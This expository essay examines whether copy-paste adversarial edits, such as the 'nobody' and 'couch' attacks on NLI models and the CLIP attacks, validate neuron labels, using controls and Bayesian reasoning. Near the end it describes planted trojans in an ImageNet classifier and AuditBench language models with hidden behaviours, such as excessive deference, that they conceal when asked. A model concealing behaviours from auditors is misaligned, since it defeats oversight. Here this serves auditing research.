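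Srikanth and Rudinger tested this more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). They took examples that a model could answer without the context and edited the context so that the right answer changed. The rest of the input was usually still a strong cue for the old answer, but they found that a model given the full input still used the new context. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and reaches a more mixed conclusion, that such models may still rely on partial inputs in some cases.

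There is strong evidence that at least one SNLI model relies on the word "nobody". *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) scores each input word by the effect of leaving it out, and "nobody" was the most important word every time it appeared in a contradiction. The result depends partly on how that effect is measured, because scores based on the model's confidence ranked some known giveaway words as low as fifth or sixth.

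#### The same data, different reliance

Serrano and colleagues devised a test that doesn't require editing sentences. They took the test pairs containing a word strongly associated with one answer and separated the pairs where that answer is correct from the pairs where it isn't. If a model ignores the association, its errors should be equally common in both groups.

Poliak and colleagues report that "sleeping" occurs 108 times and goes with contradiction 88% of the time, which makes about 95 usual cases and 13 unusual ones. Suppose a model gets 93 of the 95 right but only 7 of the 13. If its eight errors had fallen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 45,000 tries. (The unusual cases might also be harder for other reasons. Serrano and colleagues suspect that some are of lower quality.)

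Pooling about 50 words per answer, they found very strong evidence of reliance in every model they trained on SNLI, including three copies of RoBERTa-large (a Transformer pretrained on a large amount of other text) and an LSTM trained from scratch. The two types of model differed on QNLI, a dataset about whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The evidence of reliance was again overwhelming for the LSTM ($p = 3.1 \times 10^{-61}$), but the three RoBERTa models had p-values of 0.006, 0.024 and 0.053. We therefore can't tell from a correlation in the training data how strongly a particular model will rely on it.

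### What the neuron's label added

Anyone with the list of contradiction words could have written the "nobody" attack without examining the model's internals. The 50 words that Serrano and colleagues found most associated with contradiction also include "couch" and "sitting". Wallace and colleagues found that attacks taken directly from such lists work on SNLI. Such attacks also work on other tasks. In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022), words chosen only from training-data statistics fooled a classifier for unfair contract terms, though less often than words found with the model's gradients.

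This severely weakens premise 4. By adding "nobody", Wallace and colleagues made a network whose neurons had no labels classify 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions. If Mu and Andreas's network is about as sensitive to the word, the error had about a 99% chance of occurring even with a wrong label for Unit 39. If a correct label made the error certain, seeing the error would multiply the odds that the label is right by only $1/0.9943$, or about 1.006.

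The couch attack is harder to predict from the data because different patterns favor different labels. "Couch" suggests contradiction, but the edit also lengthens the hypothesis from six words to nine. Gururangan and colleagues found that 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven words or fewer (counting punctuation), while the median for neutral ones is nine. Length therefore favors neutral, which is also the correct label. Anyone checking whether the data predict a label has to decide how to combine such patterns before seeing the result. A simple way is to run a hypothesis-only model on the edited hypothesis.

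Unit 99, the high-overlap neuron, doesn't correspond to any single word, but its pattern also shows up in counts. The premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of SNLI's entailment pairs and only 0.2% of its other pairs.

Unlike a word list, the labels identify a neuron that an engineer can remove to test whether the effect passes through it. The formulas also contain conditions that no list of single words has, such as Unit 39's requirement that the premise contain no adverb.

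The word counts strengthen the doubts about Unit 39's formula. If the neuron fires on at least 500 of the 10,000 pairs used for labelling, its published IoU of 0.465 would require "nobody" to occur in more than 2% of those pairs, but the word occurs in only 0.43% of the training pairs. At that rate, the IoU could be at most 43/500, or 0.086. A score of 0.465 would be possible if the neuron fired on about 90 pairs, so perhaps the 500-pair minimum didn't apply. Otherwise, the formula or the score must be wrong.

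Word counts can also make a label easier to understand. Mu and Andreas list Unit 473 as unclear. Its formula mostly requires that the hypothesis not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", and the neuron's weight for the contradiction class is negative. All three are among the ten contradiction words that Poliak and colleagues give. The neuron may indicate that the usual signs of contradiction are missing.

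The labels probably added more in the image cases. Probably few photographs of viaducts contain washing machines, so a table of objects and scenes would hardly have led anyone to paste washing machines onto a forest path. Mu and Andreas don't report how often viaducts and washing machines occur together, but anyone with Places365 could count. If they almost never do, premise 4 is much better supported here than for "nobody". Simpler shapes in the training data, such as the rows of arches in viaducts, may still be responsible for the error.

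Some text attacks also can't be fully explained by simple word counts. Wallace and colleagues attacked models that answer questions about a paragraph, and found word sequences that made them choose a planted answer. Some words in these sequences never appear near real answers of that type. When the researchers built sequences from the words most strongly associated with such answers, the best one worked only slightly better than inserting the planted answer by itself.

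### What transfer between networks can tell us

Mu and Andreas also compare networks trained on the same data to tell whether an error comes from the data or the model. An error that several networks make probably comes from the data, while an error that only one makes is probably specific to that network. They therefore trace the blue-water error, which recurred in several networks, to a bias in Places365, and the igloo error, which only ResNet-18 made, to that model.

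The other two image edits seem to weaken this reasoning. The washing machines led two of the three other networks to predict "viaduct", the same number that predicted "grotto" after the recolouring. By the same rule, Places365 would contain a bias linking washing machines to viaducts. The cradle led one of the three to predict "fire escape", which fits neither category.

Transfer shows only that the cause is probably something the networks share. All four are convolutional networks, trained on the same photographs to choose from the same 365 answers. They are also shown the same edited photograph, and if the pasted object really does look like part of the new class, any reasonable classifier might make the mistake.

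An error that doesn't transfer to another model may still come from the training data. On QNLI, the LSTM relied on word patterns that RoBERTa seems to have used much less, though both were trained on the same pairs. The igloo error could similarly come from a pattern in Places365 that only ResNet-18 learned.

#### Similar neurons in different networks

An error may also transfer because different networks develop similar neurons. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looks for such neurons in eight vision models. The researchers ran the same images through two models at a time and correlated each neuron's activations in one model with those of every neuron in the other, across all images and positions. They kept pairs in which each neuron was among the other's five closest matches. Across several models, they typically found around 50 shared concepts, including body parts, contours and the colour red.

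These models had different architectures and training goals, and the researchers conclude that certain visual concepts are inherent in the natural world. But six of the eight models had trained on ImageNet, so the similarity may come partly from training on the same photographs. It can't come only from correlations between photographs and class labels, because some of the models learned without labels.

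In a follow-up, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues compared language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They found that neurons shared across models tend to respond to one coherent thing, while neurons that respond to a mix of things usually have no counterpart in other models. They suggest that each network mixes features in its own way. This finding fits the contrast between the blue-water and igloo errors, since Unit 483, which responds to one kind of water, would be more likely to have counterparts than a neuron that responds to ice, fountains and martial arts gyms.

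The washing-machine neuron seems to be an exception, because its label mixes laundry machines with viaducts and its error still transferred. Perhaps it detects a single feature, such as rows of arches. If so, other networks could easily have a similar neuron, and the published formula would describe it poorly.

Most neurons have no counterpart, and the fraction that do shrinks as models grow. Dravid and colleagues found that the number of shared neurons rises roughly as the total number raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had very few matches, so the matches depend on learning and not just on the method. But the study covers Transformers, so its conclusions may not apply to older scene classifiers.

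#### Separating the two readings

A shared bias in the data and similar neurons can both exist, since each network may have learned the bias by forming similar neurons. Two experiments could test them separately.

An experimenter could find the neuron in ResNet-50 whose activations best match those of Unit 483, then recolour the water and calculate how much each of the two neurons contributes to the change in the gap between "swimming hole" and "grotto". Suppose the gap changes by 3.0 in both networks, and Unit 483 contributes 1.8. If its match contributes 1.6, the two networks make the error in much the same way, whereas if it contributes only 0.1, they make the same error through different neurons.

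To test the role of the data, the experimenter could recolour the training photographs so that water in swimming holes is blue as often as water in other scenes, then retrain ResNet-18. If the error disappears, the correlation in the data was probably necessary for it. For the igloo, retraining the same network several times on the original photographs, from different random starting weights, would be enough. An error that appears in only one of those networks is specific to that training run rather than caused by the architecture.

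Changing the data is hard. Serrano and colleagues reweighted SNLI's training pairs to weaken at once the associations between 3,866 words and the labels. Models trained on the reweighted data still relied on the words. One reason may be that so few examples go against the associations. Of the pairs containing "nobody", 2,368 are contradictions and 13 are not. To balance that word alone, each of the 13 would have to count about 364 times as much as each of the 2,368, and the model would still train on only 13 different examples. The reweighting also strengthened the associations between two-word phrases and the labels, so the models could have learned much the same patterns from those phrases.

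A different dataset could avoid this problem. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) builds sentence pairs from questions with correct and incorrect answers. In the pairs from film questions, negation words were no longer among the words most associated with hypotheses that don't follow. If the same BiLSTM, trained on such pairs, still treated "nobody" as a sign that the hypothesis doesn't follow, SNLI's word patterns couldn't be the only cause.

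### Predictions on which the label and the data disagree

A copy-paste edit would be much better evidence for a label if the label predicted a different result from the one the training data would lead us to expect. Unit 39's formula makes such a prediction. Suppose the premise in the published example becomes "Three women quietly prepare a meal in a kitchen". Based on the word counts, we would still expect contradiction, because examples containing "nobody" are nearly always contradictions. According to the formula, however, the adverb keeps Unit 39 off, so it should no longer push the model towards contradiction. The model's answer might not change, because other neurons also respond to "nobody", so the experimenter would have to measure Unit 39 itself.

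Edits to the premise are useful because each SNLI premise came with three hypotheses, one for each answer. A word that appears only in premises therefore occurs about equally often with all three answers, so its counts don't help predict the answer. Changing "woman" to "man" in the premise should activate Unit 870, the gender-sensitive neuron, and favour contradiction, while single-word counts would predict no change. However, a table of word pairs might predict the same shift as the neuron's label, since a hypothesis about a woman often contradicts a premise about a man. The fairest comparison is with the best simple predictor that can be built from the data.

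In a third case, Unit 941 favours entailment and its formula includes "inside" and "indoors" in the hypothesis, but both words are on Serrano and colleagues' list of 50 contradiction words. The hypothesis in the pool example contains "inside", and the model answered entailment, which fits Unit 941's label better than the word counts. This supports the label only slightly, because entailment was the right answer to the original pair and the model may have worked it out from the premise. Unit 133 pushes away from entailment on the same words, so the experimenter would also need both neurons' activations.

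The most convincing test would compare two networks that were trained on the same data but have different neuron labels. An experimenter could train the BiLSTM twice on SNLI from different starting weights and label the neurons in both networks. Suppose only the first network has a neuron for "couch" words with a large weight for contradiction. The experimenter then adds "near a couch" to the same 500 entailment pairs and tests both networks on them. If the first network answers contradiction for 60% of the pairs and the second for 35%, the label has predicted a difference that word counts in the training data couldn't, because they are the same for both networks.

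Testing one word wouldn't be enough, since two networks can differ for many reasons. With fifty words, some favouring each network, the experimenter could check whether the differences in the labels match the differences in the error rates. A mismatch would be harder to interpret than a match, because a network without a labelled "couch" neuron may spread the same effect over several neurons. It may also have a neuron that responds only to that word but fires on fewer than 500 pairs, too few for Mu and Andreas's procedure to label it.

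## Success rates, controls and failed predictions

A successful edit can be strong evidence for a neuron's label or almost none, depending on how many edits the experimenter tried and how often the same kind of edit succeeds when the label is wrong. Mu and Andreas give neither number, but later researchers measured success rates for similar attacks, some with controls.

### Counting the attempts

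Suppose a label is wrong and each edit based on it has a 5% chance of producing the predicted error by accident. The chance of at least one success in 40 independent tries is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} = 0.87$$

Mu and Andreas published four successful image cases. If each try had a 5% chance of succeeding by accident, at least four successes would occur 14% of the time in 40 independent tries and 74% of the time in 100. Pasting one object into three photographs at four sizes and four positions already makes 48 tries. These aren't independent, so the chance of at least one accidental success is lower than the formula for independent tries gives.

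The automated search by Casper and colleagues shows how much selection can matter. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They paired each of the 1,000 classes with the five classes that the network most confused with it, which gave 5,000 pairs. For each pair, they screened 300 ordinary images as patches and kept the ten that most raised the network's confidence in the wrong class. They then measured how often each patch worked when pasted at random positions into 50 photographs.

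In 4,999 of the 5,000 pairs, at least one patch fooled the network on at least one photograph, which is enough to show a striking example for each of those pairs. But only 6.9% of the 50,000 patches worked on at least half of the photographs. That rate is better than it sounds, because patches cut from photographs of the wrong class itself reached only 10.4% after the same amount of screening.

The gap was wider between unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues tried to make the network mistake clothing for things found in traffic, such as street signs and fire engines. For 87 of the 100 pairs, they found a patch that worked at least once, but only one of the 1,000 patches worked on at least half of the photographs.

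The researchers' success rate also corrects for mistakes the network was already making. It is the share of patched photographs that the network assigns to the intended wrong class, minus the share it assigns there without the patch. If the network calls 30 of 50 patched photographs "printer" but already called 4 of them "printer" before, the success rate is 52%, not 60%. The rates may still be somewhat high, because the researchers seem to have scored the patches on the same 50 photographs they used to choose them, rather than on a fresh set, which would be fairer.

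### What a control adds

Suppose we give a label a 30% chance of being faithful before the test, and a faithful label has an 80% chance of producing the predicted error. If unfaithful labels succeed with probability $u$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7u}$$

| Success rate of unfaithful labels | Probability of faithfulness after a success | After a failure |
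|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.87 | 0.08 |

The same observed error raises our confidence in the explanation from 0.30 to 0.36 in the first row and to 0.87 in the last. Without a control, we don't know which row applies.

Selective reporting can undo the benefit of a low accident rate. Suppose the experimenter in the last row tries 40 edits and reports only that at least one worked. The experimenter could almost certainly report this if the label were faithful, but could also do so 87% of the time if it were unfaithful. The report therefore raises the probability that the label is faithful only to 0.33.

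Repeating the test can make up for a weak control, but only slowly. If unfaithful labels succeed 60% of the time, eight successes in ten independent tries raise the probability that the label is faithful to 0.52. Reaching 0.87 takes 24 successes in 30 tries, whereas a single success is enough if unfaithful labels succeed 5% of the time.

The experimenter can estimate $u$ by measuring the success rate of the whole procedure with wrong labels. A colleague swaps the labels of some neurons, and someone who doesn't know which labels are genuine designs an edit from each one. This resembles the sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues, who found that many common scores for neuron explanations don't change even after massive changes to the concept annotations. If edits based on swapped labels work as often as edits based on the real ones, the success rate also fails to distinguish right labels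 from wrong ones.

How often a pasted image fools a network by chance in one setting may not apply in another. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, the researchers pasted small photographs of a target class into random images, without screening. The network's average confidence in that class was 0.24%. Success came far more easily in the search just described because the classes were easily confused, the patches were larger and the researchers had picked the best of many.

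### A measured attack on CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues ran the closest measured equivalent of the copy-paste test on a newer type of model, a Transformer version of CLIP. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its representation with those of the class names and choosing the most similar. Images and text share one space of representations, so words can describe a neuron's effect on the output. The researchers approximate each neuron's second-order effect by a single direction in that space, then write the direction as a weighted sum of a few words. One neuron's words include "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet".

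To make CLIP mistake one class for another, such as a cat for a dog, they go through the following steps.

1. Subtract the representation of "cat" from that of "dog". The result is a direction $v$ that points from the true class to the wrong one.
2. From layers 8 to 10, choose the 100 neurons whose directions $r_n$ line up most closely with $v$, whether they point towards "dog" or away from it.
3. Score each of the 30,000 most common English words by how much these neurons connect it with the wrong class.
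4. Drop synonyms of "dog" and give the 25 best words to the language model LLaMA 3. Ask it for 50 short image descriptions that mention a cat, leave out dogs and use as many of the words as possible.
5. Discard any description that names the wrong class, pick ten of the rest at random and have an image generator make ten pictures from each.
6. Remove by hand any picture that shows a dog or doesn't show a cat.

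The score in the third step is

$$w_j = \sum_{n} \gamma_{j,n}\,\langle v, r_n\rangle$$

where $\gamma_{j,n}$ is the weight of word $j$ in neuron $n$'s description and $\langle v, r_n\rangle$ measures how far the neuron pushes towards the wrong class. Suppose "elephant" has a weight of 0.3 in a neuron that pushes towards "dog" by 0.5, and a weight of −0.2 in one that pushes away by 0.4. Its score is $0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23$. The second neuron adds to the score because both of its numbers are negative.

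Gandelsman and colleagues ran the process three times for each of five pairs of classes, and CLIP classified each picture as one of the two classes in the pair. They also ran three baselines. One used 100 random neurons. Another kept the procedure but described the neurons by their indirect effects, meaning the change in the output from replacing a neuron's activation with its average. The third used no neurons, only the words whose representations were most similar to $v$. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that CLIP misclassified, with the standard deviation across the three runs.

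| True class → wrong class | Second-order effects | Similar words | Indirect effects | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 ± 0.5 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 6.3 ± 4.8 | 0.3 ± 0.5 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 ± 4.5 | 5.0 ± 2.9 | 1.0 ± 1.4 | 0.3 ± 0.5 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 ± 4.5 | 1.3 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.3 ± 1.9 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 1.0 ± 1.4 | 2.8 ± 3.7 | 1.0 ± 1.4 |

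Averaged over the five pairs, 9.7 in 100 pictures made using the second-order descriptions fooled CLIP, compared with 2.1 for similar words, 2.0 for indirect effects and 0.6 for random neurons. For dogs and deer, the second-order descriptions did clearly better than all three alternatives. For birds and frogs, their lead over similar words is 3.0 pictures in 100, smaller than the standard deviation across runs, so three runs aren't enough to establish that the neuron descriptions helped. Their lead over indirect effects for horses and automobiles is also within the spread across runs.

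The results for random neurons show that CLIP rarely misclassifies generated pictures just because they are odd and crowded. Similar words are a more demanding comparison because, like the word counts for "nobody", they test whether someone could have found the attack without describing any neurons. We again start with a probability of 0.3 that the neuron descriptions carry real information, and update it using Bayes' rule and the measured rates. If CLIP classifies a picture of a dog as a deer, the probability rises to 0.97 when the comparison is with random neurons, but to 0.75 when it is with similar words. If CLIP classifies a bird as a frog, the probability is 0.41 when the comparison is with similar words.

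The random-neuron baseline changes both the neurons and their descriptions. A baseline that kept the same 100 neurons but swapped their descriptions would have tested the descriptions more directly, because any fall in the success rate would have come from the descriptions alone.

Even the result for dogs and deer supports the descriptions as a set, not any single one. The procedure pools words from 100 neurons, and one picture usually contains several of the resulting objects. Many of the 100 descriptions could be wrong and the attack would still work, as long as the best-scoring words came from accurate ones. The researchers show heatmaps in which the added objects contribute most to the wrong answer, so something else in the picture is less likely to be responsible. But they don't report whether the neurons that supplied the words fired on those pictures.

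Removing pictures by hand leaves some doubt about the exact rates. Gandelsman and colleagues don't say how many pictures they removed in each condition, or whether the person removing them knew which condition a picture came from. If one method's descriptions produced more unusable pictures, its count out of 100 would be lower even if its usable pictures worked just as well.

### Predictions from artificial patches

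*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* takes its predictions from attacks instead of neuron labels. The researchers adjust the internal activations of an image generator until it produces a patch that makes a network misclassify any photograph of one class as another. A person then looks for something recognisable in several patches. Patches that turned bees into flies contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. When the researchers pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

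This last step tests whether the person has interpreted the patch correctly, which is more likely if an ordinary traffic light has the same effect.

The researchers averaged the network's confidence in the target class over only the six photographs out of 50 where it rose most, and they tried up to ten natural patches for most of the attacks. Both choices can inflate the result. If a patch had no effect on average, but the changes in confidence were normally distributed across photographs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best six of 50 would still show an average rise of about 16 points. Choosing the best of ten patches would add to that. This selection could explain a modest average rise, but not a jump from near zero to 97%.

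An attack can also raise a model's confidence in the intended class without changing its answer. The researchers reported four types of attack. Casper and colleagues later judged that the examples for one of them, which was meant to make the model classify traffic lights as flies, hadn't done so. The original researchers describe their evaluation as a proof of concept and call for more rigorous tests.

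### Usefulness as a criterion

Both studies treat a successful attack as a measure of understanding. Gandelsman and colleagues propose using their attack to compare interpretability methods, reasoning that better understanding should lead to better attacks. This has an advantage over asking people whether an explanation sounds right, because a convincing but false explanation usually won't help anyone fool the model. It also allows very different methods to be compared on the same scale.

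Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested methods on faults they had planted themselves. They trained an ImageNet classifier to have 12 trojans, hidden rules that link a trigger to an unrelated answer. For one trojan, they took training images that contained a fork, about one in every 1,500, and relabelled them as cicadas. They then asked 1,000 people to identify the triggers from pictures produced by nine methods. Each question had eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people identify the triggers more than half the time.

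Pictures of inner neurons helped people less than pictures of what raised the class score itself, which is discouraging for methods like that of Mu and Andreas. To choose the neurons, Casper and colleagues took the layer just before the class scores, doubled each neuron's activation in turn and chose the ten that most raised the average score of the trojan's target class. In that layer, doubling an activation $a$ adds $w\,a$ to the class score, where $w$ is the neuron's weight for that class, so this ranking improves on class weights alone because it also reflects how strongly each neuron fires. The researchers suggest that a trigger usually acts through a pattern across many neurons, and that looking at several neurons turns up irrelevant features.

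The result doesn't apply directly to formulas, because people saw artificial images rather than words. The way the researchers chose neurons may also have put the method at a disadvantage. They picked the top ten using validation images, most of which probably lacked the trigger, so a neuron that responded mainly to the trigger could easily have been left out. They also warn that failing their benchmark may not be strong evidence that a tool isn't useful.

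#### Recent benchmarks

Two newer benchmarks also plant the behaviour an investigator has to find. For *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues built 130 object recognisers that each depend on a known attribute, such as a bird detector that responds fully only when the background is a beach. An AI agent examines a recogniser and describes what it relies on. A language model and an image generator then make ten pictures that should score high according to the description and ten that should score low. The predictiveness score is the share of the 20 pictures on which the recogniser behaves as predicted.

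The researchers also score the true description, a control that copy-paste studies usually lack. This score shows how well a perfect explanation can do when the image generator makes mistakes. If the true description scores 90%, an explanation that scores 85% is nearly as good as possible.

Some recognisers depend on things that ordinary data would not suggest, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the suit. Descriptions of these recognisers were less predictive than descriptions of ones that matched familiar associations. Li and colleagues think the agent's prior beliefs may be the reason. The same bias could affect people who read neuron labels, since it is easier to predict errors that fit what we already expect.

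*AuditBench* (2026) is a similar test for language models. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, that it doesn't disclose when asked. An AI agent investigates the models with different sets of tools. Tools that examine a model's internals can help, but the agent did best with tools that only send prompts and return the answers. An investigator can therefore find a fault, and presumably predict further errors from it, without explaining any of the model's internal parts.

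#### Useful but wrong about the mechanism

Li and colleagues' benchmark shows how a description can predict behaviour well and still be incomplete. They made ten extra recognisers with two attributes each. The agent found both attributes in four of the five recognisers that needed both at once, but in only one of the five where either was enough.

A predictiveness score exposes a missing AND in a description much more readily than a missing OR. For example, a bench detector might respond fully to benches that are wooden or on a beach, while its description mentions only wood. In a test with ten wooden benches and ten others, all the wooden benches score high, as predicted. If one of the others is on a beach, it also scores high, so the description is right for 19 of the 20 benches. If the detector instead requires both wood and a beach, and only one of the wooden benches is on a beach, the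 other nine score low and the same description is right for only 11.

These recognisers each combine one model that detects the object with another that checks the attribute, and a rule lowers the score when the attribute is absent. They are also not much like trained networks with labelled neurons, so the benchmark can show whether a description matches behaviour, but not whether a neuron's label is right.

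In a real network, a label can be useful while naming the wrong part of the image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied features in CLIP's image model, where attention mixes information from the whole picture, so the region where a feature is active often isn't the region that causes the activation. One feature might seem to respond to an open mouth, but it also needs eyes and a nose. Pasting in a roaring lion's whole face would activate it and appear to confirm the label "open mouth", but pasting in only the mouth would not activate it.

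Casper and colleagues report a similar ambiguity in their copy-paste attacks. They searched for patches that would make their network mistake a redbone for a vizsla, another breed of dog, and found a coherent set. But several patches shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and the researchers couldn't tell which of these mattered. Someone could use the patches to fool the network reliably without knowing why they work.

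### What a failed attack shows

In the CLIP experiment, about 77% of the pictures meant to make the model mistake a dog for a deer failed. A picture can fail even if the neuron descriptions are right, so this figure isn't the share of descriptions that were wrong. Gandelsman and colleagues point out that the language model can leave out the true class or write an incoherent sentence, and that the image generator can drop important objects. In those cases the picture doesn't test the description.

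When the object is clearly present, a copy-paste edit might fail for three main reasons. The label may be wrong for this input, the neuron may respond too weakly to change the answer, or other neurons may outweigh it. Gandelsman and colleagues mention the last possibility for their attack on birds and frogs, where a neuron pushing towards one class may not become active if another pushes towards a different class.

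Suppose the model scores "corridor" 2.0 higher than "clean room" on the original photograph, and each unit of activation in the ice neuron shifts the gap by 0.40 towards "clean room". The table shows three failed attempts with an igloo. The model gives the same answer in all three, but the activations and scores differ.

| Rise in the neuron's activation | Neuron's share of the shift | Other neurons' share | Remaining lead of "corridor" | Likely reason for the failure |
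|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 1.66 | The neuron hardly responded |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | The effect was too weak |
| 6.0 | 2.40 | −1.00 | 0.60 | Other neurons outweighed it |

In the first attempt, the experimenter should check whether the neuron fires on ordinary photographs of igloos. If it doesn't, the label "ice" is wrong or at least doesn't cover igloos. If it does, the label holds in familiar scenes but fails in this corridor. The pasted igloo may also be too small or unrealistic, so the experimenter should try several before rejecting the label.

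In the second attempt, the neuron responds, but the answer should change only if its activation rises by more than 4.5, assuming the other neurons' share stays at 0.20. To test this prediction, the experimenter can enlarge the igloo enough that the activation should rise by that much, or choose a corridor photograph with a smaller lead. If the activation reaches 5 and the answer changes, the first igloo was too weak. If the activation doesn't rise with the size of the igloo, the label is more doubtful.

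In the third attempt, the ice neuron's share of 2.40 exceeded the lead of 2.0, enough to change the answer by itself. The failure is evidence against predicting the answer from one neuron, but not against that neuron's label. To predict such cases, the experimenter would also need to know how the other neurons respond to the igloo.

A prediction can also fail if "clean room" scores higher than "corridor" but lower than a third class, such as "igloo". Comparing only the two named classes would make this look like a success, so the experimenter has to check the scores for all 365 classes.

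Someone who believes in a label could use these distinctions to blame every failure on a weak edit or on interference, and then no result would count against the label. To prevent this, the experimenter should decide before running the model how large a rise in activation counts as a response, and apply the same rule to the successes. If the answer changes as predicted but the neuron's activation doesn't rise by that much, the edit counts as a failure for the label.

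It also helps to report separately how often the neuron responds to the planned edits and how often the model gives the predicted answer when it does. Suppose the neuron responds in 30 of 50 edits, and the model gives the predicted answer in 12 of those 30 and in 5 of the other 20. The label was right about the neuron 60% of the time. The overall success rate of 17 in 50 doesn't show this, and it includes five errors that the neuron didn't help to cause.
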